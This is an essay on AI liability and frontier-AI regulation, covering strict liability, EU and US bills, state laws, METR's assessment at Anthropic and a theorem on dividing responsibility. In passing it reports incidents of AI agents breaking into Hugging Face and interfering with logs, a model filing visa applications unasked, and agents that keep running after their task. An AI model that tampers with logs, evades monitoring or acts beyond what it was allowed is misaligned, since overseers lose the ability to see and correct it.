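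Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm and a 1-in-10 chance of causing an ordinary accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would add $10 billion to the damages it owes after the ordinary accident, because a 1-in-10 chance of paying $10 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion.

The arithmetic is simple, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of something that had never happened. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right addition would be $100 million instead. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) still regards liability as a promising way to control AI companies if lawmakers change the law.

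Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, takes a different approach. This is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July for American states to adopt. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
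- more than $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause such harm if their developers have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. A developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a rule similar to California's AB 316. The bill would also cancel contracts that make smaller companies reimburse the developer.

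A coating that causes $50 million of harm might well fall below all of these thresholds. But the bill adds up the deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over 12 months. If one model helped 20 different firms design products that each made 30 people seriously ill, the total would be 600, and the developer would be liable. This is a sensible way to catch a widespread fault, but it means a worker's right to compensation could depend on how many other people the model had injured.

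The Tsalidis bill doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so it leaves the judgment-proof problem (developers being unable to pay the damages they owe) unsolved for the disasters it is meant to prevent. The United States handled a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. AI developers could set up such a fund, although a large enough catastrophe would exhaust it.

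Payment after a catastrophe also comes too late for the people it killed. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Under negligence, a company might avoid looking for dangers because victims could use its findings to sue it. Strict liability weakens that motive, since the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger. But Ramakrishnan is probably right that companies shouldn't be the only ones looking for risks.

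### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and some details will vary between countries.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively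 difficult, as long as the victim shows that a defect is likely.

In the coating case, the workers could sue the coating's manufacturer without discussing AI, because the coating is itself a product. Suing the company that trained the model would be harder, because they would have to show that the AI system was defective too.

The manufacturer can avoid liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence for that kind of product. This test is stricter than asking whether a competent chemist would have noticed the defect, since an obscure study or an unusual laboratory test might defeat the defence. But if the danger was undiscoverable, the workers could lose under Europe's strict liability rules just as they would under negligence.

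The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would still have required victims to prove fault, but it would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. In the coating firm's calculation, the aim would have been to raise the 30% chance of proving negligence. Without the directive, people whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as someone an AI system unfairly rejects for a job, must rely mostly on other national and European laws.

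### The American bills

American courts haven't settled whether AI models are products. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a court let a product liability claim against Character.AI over one of its chatbots go ahead. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes wrong or how careful its developer has to be.

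U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would make the developer of an AI system liable on any of four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The fourth ground is strict liability, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". A court could infer a defect from the type of accident, without proof of exactly what had gone wrong in the system. This would help victims who can't inspect the developer's work.

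Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, an operator would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator could have to pay instead. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. State laws would remain in force unless they conflicted with the bill.

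The bill does not fit the coating case neatly. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system for commercial use, so the coating firm might count as the developer of its own agent. But its strict liability ground concerns defects that existed when the system was sold or distributed, and the firm never sold its agent, so the workers might still have to prove that the firm designed it carelessly.

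Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes the draft the closest of the federal proposals to this view.

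The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, sounds similar but requires fault and covers only hacking. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal as well as civil penalties, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

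| Law or proposal | Who pays | For what | Does taking care help the defendant? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Injury, and some damage to property and data, from a defective product | No, but an undiscoverable defect can be a defence | Applies after December 9 |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Injury, property damage, and financial, reputational or emotional harm | Yes on design and warnings, no on dangerous defects | Bill |
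| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties from AI agents | No | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Hacking | Yes | Bill |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophes | No | Model for state laws |

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a compromise at the September hearing. He asked Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Liu. That would cover the injured workers without making developers pay for every wrong answer a chatbot gives.

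### Dogs, foxes and wolves

The proposals so far assume that somebody can identify a responsible company. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard University also consider agents for which nobody can identify one. They take their categories from medieval English law, which treated animals differently depending on how dangerous they were and whether they had an owner.

The "canine agentic framework" in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) sorts AI systems the way people sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. Most dogs counted as safe, and the law controlled dangerous ones through their owners. People tolerated foxes but killed wolves.

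| | Someone is clearly in charge | Nobody is clearly in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives bad advice. The city corrects the mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates it, but its creator may be liable for malice or extreme carelessness. |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital or manufacturer is liable and faces closer regulation. | Wolf: agents that earn money, write software and create more agents. Victims may have nobody to sue. |

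In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock says a bank's website could refuse any agent without a digital "collar" that identifies its owner, and a shop could let unidentified agents browse but not buy. He also worries about "stray dogs", agents that keep running after finishing their original task because nobody has switched them off. For wolves, he suggests that society might eventually consider some form of legal personhood.

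Under the framework, the coating agent counts as a pit bull because it has an obvious owner and can cause serious harm. The framework is less helpful for deciding whether the developer or the operator should pay. When a dog bites someone, the victim normally sues the owner and rarely the breeder. If AI agents are like dogs, the coating firm should pay before the company that trained the model, which is nearly the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute wants.

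Treating "wolf" as a description of the agent alone is also risky. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI had started those agents and later came forward, so they were more like pit bulls that had escaped from their owner's yard. If an agent became a wolf with no owner once a company lost control of it, the company would benefit from losing control. The English common law that followed avoided this by making anyone who kept a wild animal strictly liable for the harm it did.

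### New products and open models

The most common objection is that strict liability will discourage innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the magazine Reason, argued that bills including the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Some senators at the September hearing also emphasised the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

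Supporters can reply that the workers' injuries cost $50 million under any rule, and that liability only determines who pays. That is a good answer when the company receives most of a product's benefits, but some companies receive only a small share. Suppose a coating is worth $2 million to society, but competitors soon copy it, so its inventor earns only $300,000. If the coating's expected harm is $500,000 and nothing can reduce it, a strictly liable inventor won't sell the coating, and society loses $1.5 million in net benefits. Governments could subsidise such products, but they would have to identify them first.

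The Illinois General Assembly has considered the opposite approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect developers from liability for very large harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Published protocols might help outsiders see what a developer does. But a merely careless developer would expect to pay nothing for a disaster, so the bill would remove the financial reason to prevent it.

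Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a harder problem. Their developers can't monitor how people use the models or withdraw a dangerous version, and often earn little from them. Tsalidis's bill would make a developer liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving its released model or any model derived from it. People so often remove the safeguards from open models that a court might consider nearly any misuse foreseeable.

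More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they help defenders and increase transparency. A liability rule might have the same effect as a ban for a small developer that couldn't get insurance. The computing threshold in Tsalidis's bill would exempt most small developers, while the EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. However, nobody can reverse an open-weight release, which is a good reason to demand more care beforehand.

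### Careless operators

If only developers pay, operators may become more careless. In the coating case, the operator decides whether to pay for the review. If the developer had to cover the whole $50 million, the operator would expect to lose nothing and would skip the review. The developer would spend $200,000 on the review to avoid an expected loss of $500,000, but it may not know that the coating exists.

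One solution is to split the damages between the developer and the operator. With the earlier numbers, the operator would choose the review if it expected to pay more than 40% of the damages and had the money to do so. The developer would still have a reason to train its model to account for toxicity. Tsalidis exempts operators from the model bill's new strict liability but lets victims sue them under existing law, so a careless operator could still be held liable. A developer could also make access to its model conditional on a proper review.

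Pearson (2026), by contrast, would shield AI users from negligence claims because the models are so complex and unpredictable. This seems reasonable for someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but much less so for a firm that gives an agent a laboratory and sells what the agent designs.

### Who pays in the coating case

If a competent chemist would have spotted the danger, the workers would have a good product liability claim against the coating's manufacturer, and in many places against the seller too. They wouldn't have to prove that either company was careless. The operator would normally count as the manufacturer if it produced the coating or had it made under its own name. If it only sold the formula, the second firm might count as the manufacturer instead.

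People who hold this view would also make the developer pay if a weakness in its model contributed to the harm. Current law leaves it unclear whether the developer would have to. The CLAIM Act might allow such a claim, while the Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow it only if the harm reached the bill's thresholds.

If nobody could have discovered the danger, the workers might still get nothing under the product rules. European law allows a defence for undiscoverable defects, and many American courts require the risk to have been foreseeable. The workers would reliably be compensated only under the stricter rule for dangerous activities, and only if the company had enough money or insurance.

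## The view that governments should check AI research systems before harm occurs

The fourth view is that governments should check the most powerful AI systems before they hurt anyone, as they already check new medicines and aircraft. Compensation paid afterwards can cover the injured workers' medical bills but can't repair their lungs. The proposals mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

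One argument for this is that some harm is too large or too permanent for damages to put right, even under strict liability.

The other argument is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of systems that nobody outside it can see. Developers often use new models for their own research before they sell them. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so checking models at the point of sale wouldn't have prevented it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and others asked for independent evaluations before companies deploy a model, even internally. They object that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

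That month, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had just asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face break-in.

### What three states require

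California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

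New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Until then, none of the three laws requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its published framework.

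The definitions also leave a gap, because the California and New York laws treat a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. Most kinds of incident are reportable only if somebody has been harmed. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

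The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under these rules. Its agents did interfere with logs, but California's exception for that kind of deception doesn't cover evaluations designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's test was one. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent disasters, because near misses are often the best warning of them.

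### The White House's demand for incident reports

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration has generally preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as the vice president emphasised in September. The administration took a harder line on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them.

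In response, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, issued its demand for incident reports and called it "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no indication of what would happen to a company that did not report. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it cites no law and doesn't define an incident. Read broadly, the term would cover near misses that the state laws leave out, but the lack of a definition would also let a company decide for itself what to report.

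A company may not report an incident if doing so mainly gives regulators a reason to punish it. In November, the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That could produce more reports, but it would also let some careless companies escape with light penalties.

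### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who evaluates the models | Distinctive rule |
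|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

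The SAFE AI Act is the proposal most relevant to AI research. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer deployed it internally, so they could examine a research agent that the company never meant to sell. They would also be present as the agent changed, whereas a licence granted at release can go out of date. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

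The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't say how much oversight is enough, so a great deal would depend on the officials who set the levels.

The proposals have changed quickly in how they treat state law. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden state rules for frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It was the basis of the first FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, that version would still have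 overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

Obernolte, a Republican, hasn't formally joined the revised bill, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Bills lapse when a new Congress takes office in January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

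### A wait before AI helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation that include outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait and is delaying part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

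The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. Suppose the next model takes 360 days to build with the older model's help, and using the new model would double the speed. Without a wait, the developer finishes in 180 days. With a 60-day wait, it works for 60 days at the old speed and finishes the rest in 150 days, for a total of 210. The rule therefore delays the next model by 30 days. By the same calculation, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by one week.

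If the new model made the work ten times as fast, the developer would finish in 36 days without the rule and in 90 days with it. The rule therefore has the greatest effect when AI speeds up research the most, which is also when people have the least time to notice a problem.

A waiting period is useful only if somebody tests the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are bad. A developer might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which produces a "much stronger" model.

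### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Some evidence already exists on how well outsiders can check a developer's research. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the evaluator METR had staff at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

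METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

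Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could "accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

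Anthropic's explanation reasonably justifies not publishing the evidence. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors do the same, which could make the risks worse. This concern is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to public officials in private.

A committee of the British Parliament tested this in November, when its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full report. Anthropic's White (2026) refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

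METR's access was still valuable because it exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed internally. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

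In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report more severely, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR considered a survey of how people at the company used the model to be weak evidence about the overall risk.

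These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can find mistakes and omissions in a company's account of itself. But they depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about offending the company they inspect.

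### Capture, delay and inexperienced officials

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company as large as Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers and can wait three months, but a smaller competitor might not survive the expense and delay. The rules would then protect the companies that asked for them. In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought such accusations before.

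Supporters can reply that most of these rules exempt small companies. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would not have to publish a safety framework or observe a waiting period. This weakens the objection, though a new competitor would still face the full burden once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Sacks and Hashim want very different policies, but both have a reason to keep developers from writing the rules. The same worry applies to auditors. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers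 to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and an auditor who depends on a developer for business may hesitate to criticise it.

One objection is that slower AI research also slows medical research, and people die while they wait for treatments. Amodei takes this objection seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still supports a slowdown because he believes safety work needs time to catch up. Under his proposal, scientists could still use existing models for medicine. A licensing rule could harm patients more, since it might keep a new model from them while the regulator decided whether to approve it.

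Slow government can also make safety rules late. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Anthropic kept up the pace that METR estimated, it would make progress in those 18 months that would have taken about three years at its earlier rate. The draft partly allows for this by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

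Critics also doubt that officials know enough to judge the most advanced systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. An overworked agency might approve a dangerous model or hold up a harmless one.

There are roughly five frontier developers, so a regulator wouldn't need many inspectors. Repeating METR's project at all five at once would take about 13 people. A regulator would need more than that because METR studied a single question. It would also have to compete with AI companies for skilled people. But part of the knowledge gap between regulators and companies comes from company secrecy, and a right to see a company's evidence would narrow it.

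### Which rules would have reached the coating firm

None of these AI rules would have made the coating firm show its design to anyone. The three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, and the firm only used such a model. The federal proposals and Amodei's wait also focus on frontier models and their developers. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover the firm would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses, and officials could hardly inspect them all.

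The rules might have applied to the company that trained the model. If it was large enough, it would have had to publish a safety framework, but these frameworks deal with catastrophes and needn't mention industrial coatings. Injuries spread over many workplaces and several months probably wouldn't count as a single incident, and the developer might not have learned of them in time to report them. The SAFE AI Act might make the developer liable to the workers if a court decided that designing a toxic coating was an unintended action against them. That is uncertain, because the firm that sold the coating had asked the agent to design one.

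Older rules on chemicals may fit the case better. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act generally requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical, whether a chemist or an AI agent designed it. If the agent had invented a new molecule, its manufacturer would normally have had to submit it for review, but the manufacturer would not have had to give this notice if the agent had only mixed existing chemicals in a new way, as with many coatings.

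Even a review might have missed the danger. The Act doesn't routinely require toxicity tests before a company gives notice, so the agency might have had little evidence of what the coating would do to workers' lungs.

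## The view that responsibility should be shared, or borne by the AI system itself

Several people and companies can contribute to a harm, as in the coating case, without any one of them seeming responsible for all of it. Some who hold the fifth view would have everyone involved share responsibility. Others would make the AI system a legal person with its own assets, so that victims could sue it.

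### When each defendant owes the whole amount

Courts can already make several parties share responsibility for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect full compensation from any one of them, and whoever pays can then ask the others for their shares.

Suppose a court finds the operator 70% responsible and the seller 30% responsible for $50 million in injuries to workers. The seller can pay the full amount, but the operator has only $10 million. If each owed only its own share, the workers would get $15 million from the seller and $10 million from the operator, which is half of what they are owed. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $50 million from the seller, which can recover at most $10 million from the operator.

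The seller then has to pay at least $40 million, far more than its share. Many American states have limited the rule for this reason, while the EU's new product rules keep it. Supporters can reply that somebody has to bear the loss if the operator goes bankrupt, and that the seller, unlike the workers, did something wrong. The rule also gives a seller a good reason to ask whether its supplier checks its designs.

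Joint and several liability divides responsibility only among parties that are already liable, so a court must first decide who is liable. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests looking at who accepted what from whom. A model proposes an action, but the agent built around it can ignore the proposal, so responsibility moves "downstream" to whoever accepts a result and acts on it. He holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it, but expects most investigations to end in a compromise between several parties.

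On this approach, the seller is responsible for accepting an untested formula. But the workers are furthest downstream, and they had no way to test the coating. A party should be held responsible for accepting something only if it had a realistic chance to examine or refuse it.

### Owing amends without being at fault

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for what an autonomous system does, but argues that people can still owe amends. If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

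Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one party's agency ends and another's begins. Parents shape how a child behaves, though the child also acts independently. Similarly, developers choose an AI system's training data and rewards, and decide when training is complete. The people who deploy the system are entangled with it too, because they determine the situations in which it operates.

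When such a system hurts someone, Goetze thinks these people should apologise, compensate the victims where possible, explain what happened and change the system. In some cases they should stop building that kind of system. Kiener asks less of the people he considers answerable, who mainly owe an explanation.

Entanglement also entitles people to some credit for the good a system does, much as parents can be proud of a child. A firm that takes credit for the successful products its agent designs can hardly deny responsibility for the harmful ones.

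The weak point is that Goetze measures the strength of the obligation by how important the connection is to a person's identity. An investor who set up the coating agent and forgot about it would then seem to owe less than a conscientious engineer who thought of it as her life's work, which seems backwards. Goetze's better argument for the duties of computing professionals is that they are usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct it. But that argument depends on who could have prevented the harm, which is close to the ordinary test for negligence.

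Moral entanglement also leaves victims relying on other people's consciences. By Kun's definition, a party is accountable only if somebody can impose a sanction on it. He does cite a case in which a group shared accountability fairly well. The developers of a video surveillance system answered to an ethics board over many meetings, and the board's questions went back to the project team between meetings.

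### A theorem about dividing responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI agents become autonomous enough, no division of responsibility among individuals can meet four conditions:

1. **Causation:** only those who helped cause an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
2. **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome beforehand. Someone who could foresee it with 30% probability bears at most 30% of the responsibility.
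3. **Substance:** at least one party bears more than a trivial share.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor reviews an AI system's advice and the system adjusts to her response. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each agent partly follows human wishes and partly acts on private information. They also assume that the loop settles into a single stable pattern, that the connections between the parties stay fixed, and that a party has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if it has some effect on that outcome.

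They measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent's action falls outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is roughly the share of the agent's beliefs that the supervisor couldn't work out from her own. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy, Λ. If a loop contains several AI agents, they use the lowest value.

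Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, nobody's share can be larger than that either. If n parties are in the loop, their shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Full allocation is impossible if this total is below 1, which happens when

Λ > 1 − 1/n

Here n counts both the people and the AI agents in the smallest loop that contains at least one of each.

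Suppose an agent has an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7. Its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so each party can bear at most 44% of the responsibility. In a loop of one person and one agent, 0.56 exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The two shares can total at most 88%, leaving at least 12% unassigned. With three parties, the threshold rises to about 0.67 and the maximum shares total 132%, so the theorem no longer rules out assigning all of the responsibility.

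However, the third party could be a second AI agent. The one person would still bear at most 44% of the responsibility, so the two agents would bear at least 56%. Anyone who thinks only humans can be responsible will find this no better than a responsibility gap.

According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, audits and oversight boards can't solve the problem while the agent's autonomy stays the same. Showing the supervisor more of the agent's reasoning could solve it by lowering epistemic autonomy. If epistemic autonomy fell from 0.7 to 0.6 in the example, compound autonomy would be 0.48, just below the threshold for two parties.

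### How much the theorem shows

The theorem doesn't apply to strict liability because strict liability drops the foreseeability condition. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the other three conditions can hold without it, using an example in which a party with 30% foresight bears half the responsibility. A court could likewise make the coating firm pay for everything because the firm helped cause the injuries. That would settle who pays, but it wouldn't show that the firm deserved all the blame.

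Even for blame, and even in cases without AI or a loop, the foreseeability condition requires more for responsibility than ordinary moral judgement does. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee a 1 in 6 chance of the death, so the condition would limit his responsibility to about 17%, but nearly everyone would hold him fully responsible.

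Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof also makes the doubtful inference that if people can't predict an agent's choices, they can't foresee the outcome. Suppose nobody can predict which of 1,000 formulas an agent will choose, but 900 of them are toxic. Anyone who knows this can foresee a toxic coating with 90% probability, even if compound autonomy is close to 1 and the supposed limit is therefore close to zero. The proof needs a further assumption to exclude such cases.

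The model also fits real organisations poorly. The theorem covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, but in most companies, managers outside the loop choose the task, set the budget and can stop the work. In the coating case, the agent and the staff of the contract laboratory might form a loop, but the firm wrote the brief and let the design go to market, so the theorem doesn't apply to the workers' injuries.

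Tibebu and Shemtaga also treat full accountability as always possible in one-way arrangements, where the AI agents never respond to human feedback. In their model, more human feedback can make accountability harder, which is odd in the case of the coating firm, whose main failure was giving no feedback.

They illustrate the theorem with invented organisations:

| Example | Compound autonomy | Threshold | Result |
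|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with AI diagnosis and treatment advice | 0.175 | 0.667 | Full allocation possible |
| Financial trading firm | 0.621 | 0.667 | Full allocation possible, but only just |
| The same trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.667 | 10% of responsibility unassigned |
| Government office where officials review AI drafts | Not needed | None, because there is no loop | Full allocation possible |

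Tibebu and Shemtaga also used tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups to confirm that the calculations are consistent with the model, but they haven't measured the autonomy of agents in any real organisation.

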